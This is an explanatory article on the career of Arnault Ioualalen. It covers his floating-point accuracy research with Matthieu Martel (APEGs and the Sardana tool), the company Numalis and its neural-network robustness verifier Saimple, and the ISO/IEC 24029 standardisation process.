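# The career of Arnault Ioualalen, from numerical accuracy to Numalis and AI standards

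## Who is Arnault Ioualalen, and what ideas connect his work?

Arnault Ioualalen is a French computer scientist who heads Numalis, a software company in Montpellier, and edits ISO/IEC 24029, a series of international standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks. He started out in a different field, the accuracy of ordinary numerical programs. The same method can be used in both fields. It involves computing limits that none of a program's possible results can cross, instead of trying the program on examples.

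Arnault Ioualalen has master's degrees in computer science and mathematics and a doctorate in computer science, according to his speaker biography for SIDO, a technology fair in Lyon. He then taught and did research at the University of Perpignan Via Domitia, where he worked on software that rewrites formulas so that they lose less accuracy. In 2015 he co-founded Numalis. According to Numalis' *Ensuring technology serves society’s best interests*, he founded it with Matthieu Martel, his doctoral supervisor, to turn the doctoral work into an industrial product for critical avionics code. The company later moved to artificial intelligence, where its main product, Saimple, assesses the robustness and explainability of AI models. Ioualalen edits ISO/IEC 24029 and contributes to the European standards that support the EU's AI Act. He also works with the French standards body AFNOR and the French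 health authority HAS, according to World AI Cannes, a trade event. Nearly all of this comes from Numalis or from event biographies, which are probably based on information he or the company supplied.

### Numbers with a fixed number of digits

Computers store real numbers in floating-point form, as a sign, a fixed number of digits, and a power of two that sets the scale. The common "double" format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. One tenth has an endless expansion in binary, so the machine stores the nearest number that fits. Monniaux (2008) explains in *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* that each basic operation gives the result that exact arithmetic would give on the stored inputs, rounded to fit the format. The difference between a computed value and the exact one is the rounding error.

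Most rounding errors are too small to matter, but some formulas magnify them. For example, adding 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ should give 1, but in double precision it gives 0, because 1 is too small to change any of the digits the format keeps of 10²⁰. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two formulas that are equal in algebra can give different results on a computer.

Subtracting two nearly equal numbers can also turn a small rounding error into a large one. Martel (2012), in the course slides *Interprétation abstraite pour la précision numérique*, gives the example of an almost flat triangle with sides 9.00, 4.53 and 4.53. The classical formula for its area starts from half the perimeter, which is 9.03. If rounding to three digits turns this into 9.04, the error is about a tenth of a percent. The formula then subtracts the long side and gets 0.04 instead of 0.03, an error of a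 third. The area comes out at 2.71 instead of 2.34, and the program finishes without any warning. *A New Abstract Domain for the Representation of Mathematically Equivalent Expressions*, a paper by Ioualalen and Martel, starts from the fact that the error depends on how a formula is written.

### Proof instead of samples

Programmers usually check a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. This checks the program only for those inputs, and a function of two double-precision numbers has more possible input pairs than anyone could test. Floating-point arithmetic also makes tests less reliable. Monniaux shows that on some processors, using a different compiler or adding an instruction that logs a value can change the final result, so the version installed in the aircraft may compute something slightly different from the version that passed its tests.

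Formal methods replace the sample with a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. The proof is useful only if it is sound, meaning that the property holds in the running system. In Monniaux's example, an analysis that puts a variable's maximum at 42 is unsound if the variable can reach 42.000000001. Some engineers concluded that floating-point arithmetic was too messy for such proofs. Monniaux answers them by pointing to Astrée, which analyses programs written in a subset of C and has been used on aircraft flight-control software. Astrée uses the source code and bounds on the inputs to compute a set containing every state the program can reach. If that set contains no overflow, no run of the program can overflow. The set may also contain states that never occur, so Astrée sometimes warns of errors that cannot happen.

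The theory behind Astrée is abstract interpretation, a formal method that follows sets of possible values through a program. The simplest sets are intervals. A single artificial neuron is enough to show the procedure: it multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant and applies a simple function. Take

y = max(0, 2a − b + 0.5),

with a anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and b anywhere in [0.1, 0.3]. The calculation works on the ends of the intervals:

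- 2a lies in [0.8, 1.2], and −b lies in [−0.3, −0.1].
- Their sum, 2a − b, lies in [0.5, 1.1].
- Adding 0.5 gives [1.0, 1.6].
- The maximum with 0 changes nothing, since every value is already positive.

So a few lines of arithmetic are enough to prove that y lies in [1.0, 1.6] for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs. In this example the bounds are also as tight as possible, because a = 0.4 with b = 0.3 gives exactly 1.0, and a = 0.6 with b = 0.1 gives exactly 1.6.

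Interval arithmetic sometimes gives bounds too wide to be useful. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and we compute x − x. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated numbers. It subtracts the largest possible value from the smallest and the smallest from the largest, which gives [−1, 1]. This bound is correct, but it can't show that the result stays below 0.5. This problem comes up all the time in neural networks, because the neurons in a layer share the same inputs.

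Loops cause a similar problem. Martel's slides include a program that multiplies a number by 0.618 twenty times. The true error shrinks as the number does, but the computed bound on the error grows because the analysis merges successive passes through the loop. He addresses this by writing out the multiplications separately, which gives the analyser more code to process. Much of the research in this area is about the trade-off between tight bounds and computing time.

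### From rounding errors to robust networks

To bound a rounding error, Martel attaches two intervals to each number, one for the value the machine stores and one for its error. For 0.1 the error is at most about 0.69 × 10⁻¹⁷ in either direction, and for 0.2 at most 1.39 × 10⁻¹⁷. Adding the two numbers combines their errors, and rounding the result adds a new error of at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the total error cannot exceed 4.86 × 10⁻¹⁷. This limit can be calculated without knowing the actual error, and the same method extends to long formulas.

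For a neural network, the intervals can represent disturbances of the input. The neuron above outputs 1.3 when its inputs have their normal values, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. If sensor noise can shift each input by up to 0.1, the interval calculation proves that the output changes by at most 0.3. A system that reports an obstacle whenever y is above 0.9 will therefore report it across the whole range. If the threshold is 1.2, the proof fails, correctly in this case, because the inputs 0.4 and 0.3 give 1.0 and the system doesn't report the obstacle.

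In a full network, each layer's output intervals become the next layer's inputs, and the looseness seen in the x − x example accumulates. A failed proof may then mean that the network is fragile, or only that the bound is too wide. To tell which, the analyst has to find a tighter method or an actual input that changes the answer.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep its level of performance when its inputs or conditions vary. The calculation above proves robustness only for one input and one size of disturbance. It does not show whether the undisturbed answer was right. It also requires a mathematical description of the disturbance, which is easy to write for a slight change in brightness but much harder for fog or a worn camera.

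Rounding errors also arise here, because neural networks run on floating-point arithmetic. Monniaux warns that reasoning based on the algebra of real numbers is unsound when applied directly to floating-point operations. A property proved for a network's idealised equations can therefore fail to hold when the network runs on a computer, if the margin is very thin.

Neural network verification has since become a field with its own tools and competitions. Several teams that build solvers back *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a common language for stating verification problems. It describes robustness as the traditional property and lets users express richer ones.

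### Who writes a standard, and what an editor decides

A proof of robustness will convince a customer or a regulator only if they agree on what had to be proved and for how large a disturbance. Standards bodies try to settle these questions in advance.

ISO and IEC are international organisations whose members are national standards bodies. France takes part through its national body, AFNOR. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 deals with artificial intelligence. *Technical Standardization Data Sheet Trustworthy AI* (2025), from Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS, counts 39 SC 42 standards and 46 projects under way. One of SC 42's working groups, WG 3, covers trustworthiness, and Numalis says the ISO/IEC 24029 series belongs to it.

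Europe has a parallel structure. EU law recognises CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the European standards organisations (Gulacsi, 2025, *European Standardization Organizations*). CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, to which France also sends a delegation. A speaker page for the OECD's *International Conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills* lists a Dr Avrin as head of that delegation.

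The AI Act connects the two structures. Bezombes (2022), in *European standardization in support of the European Artificial Intelligence regulation*, written when he was vice-chair of JTC 21, explains that a standardisation request accompanies the Act and that the European organisations respond with harmonised standards. A company that applies a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the Act. JTC 21 can adopt an ISO/IEC text, adapt it or write its own. Following the international standards does not guarantee conformity, but Numalis says it brings a company closer.

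A draft passes through up to six stages on its way to becoming an ISO standard. ISO (2020) gives them in a guide for its committees:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start the project |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes and revises drafts |
| Committee | Members of the parent committee comment until they agree on the technical content |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment on the full draft |
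| Approval | National bodies vote on the final draft |
| Publication | The standard appears |

The 2020 guide lets a project skip the committee stage under some conditions. A new common rulebook replaced the special supplement for JTC 1 on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had announced in a letter to its members. The *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (2025) lists the first two parts of ISO/IEC 24029 with the years 2021 and 2023, before the new rulebook took effect. The first part is a technical report, which has its own procedure.

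The enquiry vote is the hardest test. ISO requires at least two thirds of the committee's participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes to be negative. Suppose 30 participating members and six other countries vote. If the participating members split 21 to 9 in favour, the draft meets the two-thirds condition. But if one of the other six countries also votes "no", ten of the 36 votes are negative, which is more than a quarter, and the text goes back to the committee.

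The *ISO Secretariat Training Course* (2016) describes the project leader or editor as the driving force of a project, who maintains the successive drafts, consults experts and keeps the work on schedule. The editor also recommends how to handle each comment. Editors have no vote of their own in this process, but proposing the wording and a reply to every objection gives them real influence over a technical text, particularly one that few of the participants could have drafted.

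The working group and the national bodies make the decisions. Under the rules of ISO/IEC (2026), a working group operates by consensus, which requires resolving substantial objections, and the experts whom national bodies appoint to it act in a personal capacity. The national bodies then vote, one per country. The training course also requires editors to be neutral. Ioualalen's position somewhat strains that requirement, because his company sells software for the kind of assessment that the standards describe. If he drafted a clause that favoured his own methods, other experts could object to it in the working group, and their countries could vote against it at the enquiry stage.

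## What did he work on at the University of Perpignan?

At Perpignan, Ioualalen and Matthieu Martel found a way to store a huge number of mathematically equivalent formulas in a small structure and pick one with little rounding error.

### The DALI team and the doctorate

Ioualalen belonged to DALI (*Digits, Architectures et Logiciels Informatiques*), a research team at the University of Perpignan Via Domitia. DALI is also a team of LIRMM, a computer science laboratory in Montpellier, and the university has hosted it as such since 2011, according to LIRMM's *Rapport d'activités 2008 2013* (2020). LIRMM describes the team's aim as checking and certifying calculations and making them more precise without giving up speed.

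The team had this aim before Ioualalen's first papers on the subject. In their May 2010 talk *Accuracy Versus Time*, Thévenoux, Langlois and Martel set out to build a tool that would automatically improve both the accuracy and the speed of a calculation. They began with sums because they are simple and occur everywhere in their field. In 2009, Martel had also published a paper on improving formulas.

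Ioualalen wrote his thesis under Martel, but its title, date and jury remain unconfirmed. In 2012 the two published *A New Abstract Domain for the Representation of Mathematically Equivalent Expressions*, which introduced Abstract Program Equivalence Graphs (APEGs), and *Sardana*, which presented their software. *Synthesizing accurate floating-point formulas*, a four-page conference paper, followed in June 2013. Because both men signed all three papers, it is hard to say who contributed what.

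### Two answers to one sum

On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The exact sum is 100.8, so the first order is off by 0.8 and the second by 0.2.

With three numbers, a programmer can see which order is better, but the number of possible groupings grows very quickly as terms are added. A grouping of m terms contains the m terms and m − 1 partial sums, and a new term can join any of these 2m − 1 items. Two terms have one grouping, three terms have 3, four have 3 × 5 = 15, and five have 15 × 7 = 105. *Intra-procedural Optimization of the Numerical Accuracy of Programs* (Damouche, Martel and Chapoutot, 2015) gives the general count for n terms as 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3), which is 2,027,025 for nine terms. Martel's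 lecture slides print 2n − 1 as the last factor, which would give over 34 million, but the "2 million" cases in his tests fit the smaller number.

This count covers only the ways to group one sum. Most formulas also contain products, which a program can multiply out or factor. Each change produces new sums that can also be grouped in different ways.

### One graph for many formulas

In 2009 Tate and colleagues had already described a graph that keeps equivalent versions of a program side by side, so that a compiler can compare them before choosing one. Martel points out that these graphs can grow exponentially. They can even become infinite, because a rule such as a = 1 × a can be applied forever. Ioualalen and Martel designed APEGs to stay small. An APEG's size is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the original formula's size, while the number of formulas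 it represents can grow exponentially.

Damouche and colleagues give a small example, the formula ((a + a) + b) × c. An APEG for it takes shape in three steps:

1. The tool starts with the formula's tree, in which each operation is a node and its operands hang below it.
2. It adds alternatives that are equal in exact arithmetic. Beside a + a it places 2 × a, and beside the whole product it places the multiplied-out form (a + a) × c + b × c. Sub-expressions with the same exact value form an equivalence class, and any member of a class can stand in for any other.
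3. It adds an abstraction box containing a, a and b. The box stands for every way of grouping the sum of these three terms.

The tool reads a formula out of the graph by picking one member of each class and one grouping for each box. This small graph yields twelve formulas. In eight of them a sum is multiplied by c, and in the other four that product is expanded. Some of the twelve differ only in the order of two operands, which does not affect the rounding.

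Most of the saving comes from the boxes. A box with nine operands takes little more space than a list of nine items but represents all 2,027,025 ways of grouping them. The operands can be numbers, variables, longer expressions or other boxes. Boxes work for addition and multiplication, where the order of the operands doesn't matter in exact arithmetic.

Large boxes therefore give the tool more alternatives to choose from, so the rules that add alternatives are designed to create large boxes. According to Martel, the tool multiplies out products, factors them as far as possible and moves minus signs inward. In a − (b + c), for example, the subtraction separates a from b and c. Rewriting it as a + (−b) + (−c) gives one sum of three terms, which fits in one box.

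The tool then looks for areas of the graph where the same operation repeats. One algorithm works across such an area, boxing first one branch and then the other. Another works from the top down. In a + (b + (c + (d + e))), it can box a, b and c with the rest while leaving d + e together. A third merges nested boxes that use the same operation. These algorithms add only a polynomial number of boxes, so an APEG leaves out some equal formulas, possibly including the most accurate one.

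### Choosing an accurate version

Sardana needs a range for every input. It uses Martel's pairs of intervals to bound the rounding error of each candidate over those ranges. Computing this bound for every grouping in a nine-term box would mean analyzing two million sums, so Sardana uses a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step and never revisits earlier choices.

In the three-digit example, the search compares 100 + 0.4, which loses the 0.4, with 0.4 + 0.4, which is exact. It adds the two small numbers first, which leaves only 100 + 0.8. With nine terms, there are 36 pairs to compare at the start. After the first two terms are combined, only the seven pairs that include their sum need testing, then six, and so on. The whole search takes 36 + 28 = 64 trial additions, and a sum of n terms takes (n − 1)². Martel therefore gives the complexity as O(n²), meaning it grows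 roughly with the square of the number of terms.

A greedy search can miss the best grouping, because the pair that adds the least error now may lead to a worse addition later. The same problem arises in the rest of the graph. The quickest method picks the best member of each equivalence class separately. Martel also describes a more careful method that tests combinations. For a sum whose first part is a + a or 2 × a and whose second part is b + b or 2 × b, it tries all four combinations. Searching deeper in the graph can find better formulas, but the computation required rises steeply with each level.

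A successful search lowers a guaranteed limit on the error, but the original formula can still be more accurate for a particular input, because rounding errors sometimes cancel. Also, a formula that Sardana produces for inputs near 1 may be a poor choice for inputs near a million.

### The tests of 2012

Martel presented results from a large set of tests in his December 2012 lecture. For each problem, the testers generated as many mathematically equivalent versions as they could and gave each one to Sardana as a starting point. They then counted how many versions had each error bound, before and after optimisation. All calculations used double precision.

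The first tests used sums of nine terms, about two million versions each, with four kinds of data:

| Configuration | Signs | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All positive | 20% large values, around 10¹⁶, among small ones, around 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 2 | All positive | 20% large values among small and medium ones, the medium ones around 1 |
| 3 | Large values of both signs | 20% large values among small and medium ones |
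| 4 | Both signs | Few small values, as many medium as large |

They also tried two widths for the input ranges, a wide one of 10% of the central value and a very narrow one. In the first two configurations, the width did not affect the results.

A hand calculation for the first configuration, with two values of about 10¹⁶ and seven of about 10⁻¹⁶, shows that reordering the additions can reduce the error bound from 16 to 3. Near 10¹⁶, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so an addition can be off by 1. Near 2 × 10¹⁶, they are 4 apart, so an addition can be off by 2. A program that adds the two large values first and then the small ones one at a time makes eight additions near 2 × 10¹⁶, for a total bound of 16. If it adds the small values together first, those additions introduce almost no error. Adding their total to one large value then has a bound of 1, and adding the other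 large value has a bound of 2, for a total of 3. The greedy search finds this order. Martel's slides chart the measured bounds before and after, but don't give an average improvement.

The next tests used (x − 1)⁵ and (x − 1)⁶ in multiplied-out form. Near x = 1 the exact value is close to zero, but the separate terms are as large as 10 or 20 and have to cancel, which makes rounding errors easy to see. The six terms of (x − 1)⁵ can be grouped in 945 ways, x⁴ can be built by multiplication in two ways, and x⁵ in three, so the formula has 945 × 2 × 3 = 5,670 versions. The same reasoning gives 374,220 for (x − 1)⁶.

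The chart of all the bounds, original and optimised, runs from 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ for (x − 1)⁵, so rewriting could cut the bound by about a third at most. For (x − 1)⁶ the chart runs from 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the worst version's bound may be seven times the best version's.

The last tests used Taylor expansions, polynomials that approximate a function near a point. The testers chose inputs around a root of each polynomial, where cancellation is again strong. For these functions Martel also charted the original versions separately, so the ranges of the charts give some idea of what the optimisation changed:

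| Function | Versions | Original bounds | Original and optimised bounds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, order 8 | 30,240 | 3 to 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.5 to 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Sine, order 9 | 162,855 | 11 to 15.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 to 16 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| ln(2 + x), order 5 | 5,670 | 1.2 to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 to 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

These values are approximate because they are the limits of the chart axes. Sardana appears to have lowered the bounds for the sine well below those of any original version. The best bound for the cosine fell only slightly, and the axes show no clear gain at the lower end for the logarithm.

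The optimised versions also seem to be less spread out. In the sine chart, no more than about 20 original versions share any one bound, but the scale of the chart that includes the optimised versions goes up to 3,000. Sardana appears to have brought large numbers of differently written formulas to the same bound, so a programmer using it would depend less on starting with a good formula. However, the developers ran these tests themselves on short textbook problems, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy an industrial program would gain.

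### What Sardana left to other tools

Three years later, Panchekha, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues at the University of Washington presented Herbie in *Automatically Improving Accuracy for Floating Point Expressions* (2015). Herbie has the same goal but chooses rewrites differently. It runs the program on 256 random inputs and compares the results with ones computed to many more digits. It then finds the operations that cause most of the error and tries to rewrite them. On 28 textbook problems, it improved the accuracy of every formula by at least one bit and of some by up to 60 bits. The typical improved program ran 40% slower.

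Herbie can apply some rewrites that go beyond multiplying out and factoring. For example, it can turn √(x + 1) − √x into 1 / (√(x + 1) + √x). With three digits and x = 100, the first formula gives 0, because both roots round to 10.0, and the second gives 1 / 20.0 = 0.0500. The exact answer is about 0.0499. Herbie can also use different formulas for different inputs or replace a formula with an approximation, but an APEG contains only formulas that are exactly equal to the original.

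In return, Sardana's approach gives a bound that holds for every input in the stated range. Herbie doesn't guarantee this, since 256 samples can miss a rare bad case. Panchekha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running a verification tool on Herbie's output. They criticise Martel's approach for using a brute-force search that doesn't scale to a large set of rules, and for needing an accurate error analysis, which is hard to provide for functions such as sine. The first criticism refers to Martel's 2009 paper, and APEGs with a greedy search were a way around that problem. The second also applies to Sardana.

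Sardana's other main limit is that it works on one formula at a time. *Salsa* (Damouche and Martel, 2018) gives the example of a program that computes x = a + b, then y = c + d, then z = x + y. Sardana can't improve this program because no single line contains anything to regroup. The university had already planned to remove this limit through a doctoral position for September 2013, advertised in Université de Perpignan Via Domitia's *Compilation optimisante pour la précision numérique*, on rearranging calculations across several instructions. Sardana then handled programs in Lustre, a language for control software. The aerospace research centre ONERA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins were to supply real code.

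Salsa, which Nasrine Damouche and Martel developed, does this for whole programs with loops, conditions and functions. In the example, it substitutes the first two lines into the third and gets a sum of four terms. With a = 0.1, b = 0.01, c = 0.001 and d = 0.0001, it rewrites the sum as ((d + c) + b) + a, which adds the smallest numbers first. Ioualalen isn't an author of the Salsa paper, but Salsa includes Sardana, his joint work with Martel, as a module that improves each of these longer formulas.

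Damouche and Martel tested Salsa on seven programs. The error bound fell by more than 99%, from 4.67 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2.13 × 10⁻¹⁶, for a controller that keeps a physical quantity at a set value. It fell by about 60% for a program that tracks the position of a two-wheeled robot. All seven also ran 2% to 55% faster, partly because Salsa calculates some constants in advance. The code roughly doubled in size on average.

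An earlier result for the robot deserves more caution. Damouche and colleagues report that the original and rewritten programs disagree after the first pass through the loop, with positions of 8.68 and 8.44. This gap of almost 3% is too large to come from rounding after so few operations, and is far larger than the error bound in the Salsa paper. The two runs probably differed in some other way, such as wheel speed.

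Coward, Constantinides and Drane later combined similar techniques in *Combining E-Graphs with Abstract Interpretation* (2022). E-graphs also store many equal expressions compactly. Some rewrite rules are valid only under certain conditions. For example, x / x equals 1 only if x is not zero. Coward and colleagues use abstract interpretation to prove such conditions while the graph is still growing, whereas Sardana uses it mainly at the end, to compare the errors of the finished formulas.

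## How did research on rounding errors lead to Numalis?

Numalis initially commercialized Ioualalen and Martel's research on rounding errors. An early company profile on Spaceoneers lists three unnamed founders, "two researchers in computer science and an experienced software engineer". In the profile, the company offers to check a program's calculations quickly and make them more accurate and faster. It planned to sell first to makers of critical embedded systems, the computers built into machines such as aircraft.

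Numalis uses two accidents to explain why this work is needed. On 25 February 1991, a small clock error put an American Patriot missile about 600 metres off course, and 28 American soldiers died in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. On 4 June 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket exploded 39 seconds after lift-off because its computer tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer. The number was larger than 32,767, the maximum for a signed 16-bit integer. Calculating the variable's possible range in advance could have exposed the problem if the engineers had entered realistic flight conditions, but rewriting a formula, as Sardana does, would not have helped.

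According to the summary in Numalis' *Exchange with Arnault Ioualalen Slice.lePodcast*, Ioualalen spoke on the French podcast Slice about his move from academia to industry and the opportunities and difficulties of that path, which the company calls "still quite rare in France". Martel kept his university post and became the company's scientific adviser.

### The turn to neural networks

Numalis credits its move into AI to support from the DGA, the French defence procurement agency. In the company's 2023 funding announcement, Alexandre Lahousse, a senior DGA official, said that putting AI into military equipment requires ways to supervise and control the algorithms. Numalis doesn't say when it moved into AI, but Ioualalen and Martel were publishing on neural networks by 2019.

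The 2019 paper, *Neural Network Precision Tuning*, connects the two fields. Engineers usually train a network on a powerful computer, but a car or a rocket may have to run it on a much smaller one. Storing fewer digits saves memory and energy, but it also changes the network's answers. Ioualalen and Martel's method looks for the lowest precision that keeps this change acceptable:

1. The user chooses the largest percentage by which the outputs may change.
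2. The method treats the precision of each neuron as an unknown whole number.
3. It writes constraints that link these numbers. Working forwards, it limits how accurate a neuron's result can be, given its inputs. Working backwards, it determines how accurate the earlier neurons must be for the final output to stay within the tolerance.
4. A linear programming solver, which finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints, returns a precision for every neuron.

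The constraints can be linear because they concern numbers of digits. Each extra binary digit halves the possible rounding error, so multiplying errors corresponds to adding numbers of digits.

In *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis for Neural Networks*, Benmaghnia, Martel and Seladji (2022) adapted the idea to processors that handle only integers. Fixed-point arithmetic stores a number as an integer and sets the position of the binary point in advance. For example, with ten bits after the point, 4.43 is stored as 4,535, which represents 4,535 / 1,024, or about 4.4287.

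Their introductory example is a network with three layers of two neurons each and an error tolerance of 0.02. The largest power of two below 0.02 is 2⁻⁶, so each output needs at least six bits after the binary point. Every number must also fit into 31 bits plus a sign. For the inputs 2 and 0.5, the original network gives 74.8136 and −22.0094, and the fixed-point version gives 74.8242 and −22.0078, both within the tolerance.

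Benmaghnia and colleagues then tested seven small networks of 33 to 200 neurons. Three classified irises, wines and breast tumours, and four computed mathematical functions. With 32-bit integers, all seven could meet a tolerance of 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.001. With 16 bits, six could meet a tolerance of 2⁻⁴, about 0.06. With 8 bits, only the wine and tumour networks could guarantee even one bit after the binary point.

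They also report that the neurons needed 24% to 95% less space at a tolerance of 2⁻⁷. The largest saving was in the tumour network, whose neurons went from 600 bytes to 32. The 600 bytes count four for each of the 150 neurons and exclude the weights on the 7,500 connections, which would take another 30,000 bytes at the original precision. The saving also depends on hardware with adjustable number sizes, because the tool's C code uses the same integer size throughout.

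The 2022 paper claims that the tolerance will hold for every input in a stated range, but its argument has two gaps. The tool estimates how large each neuron's value can get by running the network on many inputs, and an untested input could produce a larger value. The derivation also adds the exponents of several errors instead of the errors themselves. Two errors of 2⁻¹⁰ add up to 2⁻⁹, but adding their exponents gives 2⁻²⁰, so the constraint can greatly understate the total error. Ioualalen is not an author of this version.

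The solver also performs poorly with large numbers of constraints. A network with 10,000 connections, tiny by current standards, produced 51,700. Benmaghnia and colleagues suggest using a different solver or giving groups of neurons the same format.

Ferro, Graillat and colleagues, researchers in Paris, tried a different approach in *Neural Network Precision Tuning Using Stochastic Arithmetic* (2022). They describe the 2019 method as focused on networks that compute mathematical functions, and point out that it compares its results with a reference that rounding errors may already have affected. Their tool, PROMISE, estimates the rounding error in the reference by running the program three times, rounding each operation up or down at random. It then lowers the precision of different parts of the network and checks whether enough digits still agree.

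In a network that recognises handwritten digits, about half the neurons could use the 16-bit "half" format regardless of how accurate the output had to be. But PROMISE tunes the network for one input at a time. When a network that approximates the sine function had to give five correct digits, PROMISE left eight variables in half precision for the input 0.5 and only four for 2.37. The constraint method is meant to cover a range of inputs, which matters more for a safety-critical system.

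Researchers are still working on this problem. In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) look for ways to reduce precision while guaranteeing the network's classifications. In *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) use an error analysis to choose the precision of the sums inside a network.

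### What Saimple takes in, computes and reports

Numalis' main product, Saimple, deals with a related problem. It limits how much a disturbed input can change a network's output, whereas precision tuning limits the change caused by rounding. The company doesn't mention precision tuning in its descriptions of Saimple.

A user gives Saimple a trained model, some input data, and the type and strength of a disturbance. Numalis' *Saimple* (2020) lists support for ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. The models can process images, time series or tables. The company's undated slides also list support vector machines, decision trees and random forests, which are older machine-learning methods. Language models were still at the research stage when Numalis made the slides.

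The slides use a picture of a runway as their example. Saimple uses abstract interpretation to bound the network's outputs for every version of the picture that the chosen disturbance could produce. If everything within these bounds counts as "runway", Saimple reports that the network is guaranteed to recognise the runway. Otherwise the result is "not guaranteed".

If the score for "runway" always stays between 0.7 and 0.9, and the score for "road" between 0.2 and 0.5, the network will choose "runway" every time. If the "runway" range were 0.4 to 0.9, the two ranges would overlap, and Saimple could not guarantee that choice from the ranges alone. The network might still choose "runway" every time, because the lowest "runway" score and the highest "road" score may never occur for the same picture.

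Saimple also produces audit reports and relevance masks, which show the parts of an input that influenced a decision. A robustness map colours stable data points blue and unstable ones yellow. One point in Numalis' slides has a "delta max" of 0.00225, presumably the strongest disturbance for which the proof succeeds. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is just over half of one step in an ordinary 256-level image, and a real camera could easily change a picture by more than that.

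Numalis says in *Neural network validation* that direct testing could take millions of evaluations and still not be enough. It also acknowledges that few experts can describe a disturbance mathematically, which a proof requires.

Saimple's performance is harder to judge because Numalis gives no benchmark scores, computing times or comparisons with other tools in its brochures and slides. The company says that the OECD and the French programme Confiance.ai list Saimple in their catalogues of tools for trustworthy AI, but being listed doesn't show how well it performs. Numalis also claims to be the first company to industrialise formal methods for validating AI.

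Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) report in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that their tool came second at VNN-COMP 2024, a competition for neural network verifiers. Like Saimple, PyRAT uses abstract interpretation, so Saimple could be publicly compared in the same way. The comparison would show how often Saimple can reach a proof and how long it takes, which matters to a buyer at least as much as the list of supported models.

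### Investors and markets

On 7 November 2023, Numalis (2023) announced that it had raised €5 million. The press release names four investors and implies that there may have been others:

| Investor | What it is |
|---|---|
| Definvest | A €100 million fund of the French armed forces ministry, managed by the public investment bank Bpifrance |
| 115K | The venture capital fund of La Banque Postale |
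| MBDA | A European missile maker owned by Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo |
| Safran Corporate Ventures | The venture capital arm of the aerospace and defence group Safran |

Numalis didn't publish how much each investor contributed or what share of the company they received. It planned to spend the money on research and international expansion. Ioualalen said that France and Europe would remain the priority for 2024, with North America and Asia as further markets. He said that the solution had "proven effective" and that Numalis could now turn its technological lead into commercial success, which suggests that selling the product was still harder than developing it.

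Three of the four named investors have a direct interest in defence, and MBDA had worked with Numalis since 2020. MBDA's praise for the company's expertise in the press release therefore comes from a partner with a financial interest, but it is still evidence that a large manufacturer found the work useful enough to continue.

Numalis names defence, transport, finance and health as its main markets, with transport covering aviation, space, rail and cars. One of the company's slides reads, "In critical applications, 'probably' safe is unacceptable". A proof is worth the extra effort in these sectors because a mistake can have serious consequences, and regulators or customers may ask for evidence before they accept a system.

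Four of the eight projects in the slides are about defence. They cover anti-drone systems, a platform for defence AI, and the detection and neutralisation of improvised explosive devices. The other four deal with AI in aircraft, self-driving trains, space exploration and the bodies that will assess products under the EU's AI Act. None of the eight is mainly about health or finance.

Bpifrance and the DGA also chose Numalis and 27 other companies for the first group of their defence accelerator, a growth programme for companies that are strategic for French defence. Numalis's announcement has no date.

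Numalis and LGM, an engineering group that specialises in complex systems, announced their partnership in 2024 at Eurosatory, a defence trade fair near Paris (LGM, 2024). They had met through GICAT, an industry association for land defence and security. LGM works on the reliability, availability and maintenance costs of the whole system, while Numalis checks its AI components with Saimple. Ioualalen argued that defence and security manufacturers need reliable, robust and explainable tools because so much is at stake. With 1,500 employees and €155 million in revenue in 2023, LGM could give Numalis access to customers that a small software company would struggle to reach alone.

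Ioualalen also helped found French Tech Méditerranée, an association of start-up entrepreneurs around Montpellier, Nîmes and Béziers, and joined its board in 2019. Members re-elected him in June 2020, according to Numalis' *Arnault Ioualalen joins the board of directors of Frenchtech Méditerranée*. He later became the association's secretary while continuing to lead its defence commission, according to Numalis' *Arnault Ioualalen*.

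### Numalis in 2026

By June 2026, Numalis had a second product, AICET. Companies can use it to measure and certify their employees' AI maturity against a French reference document, AFNOR Spec 2401, according to Business France's *Numalis*, a profile for meetings at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris. AICET doesn't depend on mathematical proofs about neural networks. Its potential market is also much wider, since few companies build AI for aircraft but almost any company may want to know whether its staff can use AI properly.

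Numalis' representatives at VivaTech included a chief revenue officer and a salesperson for small and medium-sized businesses. The company had said in 2023 that it wanted to reach businesses of all sizes with its online version of Saimple. Customers can also install Saimple on their own computers, which Numalis' *Saimple, Static Analyzer* recommends for companies with strict security requirements.

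Numalis is a small company. Its slides list 23 full-time staff, three quarters of them engineers or PhDs, and the 2024 announcement with LGM mentions 25 experts. Its 2026 headcount and revenue are unconfirmed, as is the number of paying customers for either product.

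## What has he done and argued for in AI standardisation?

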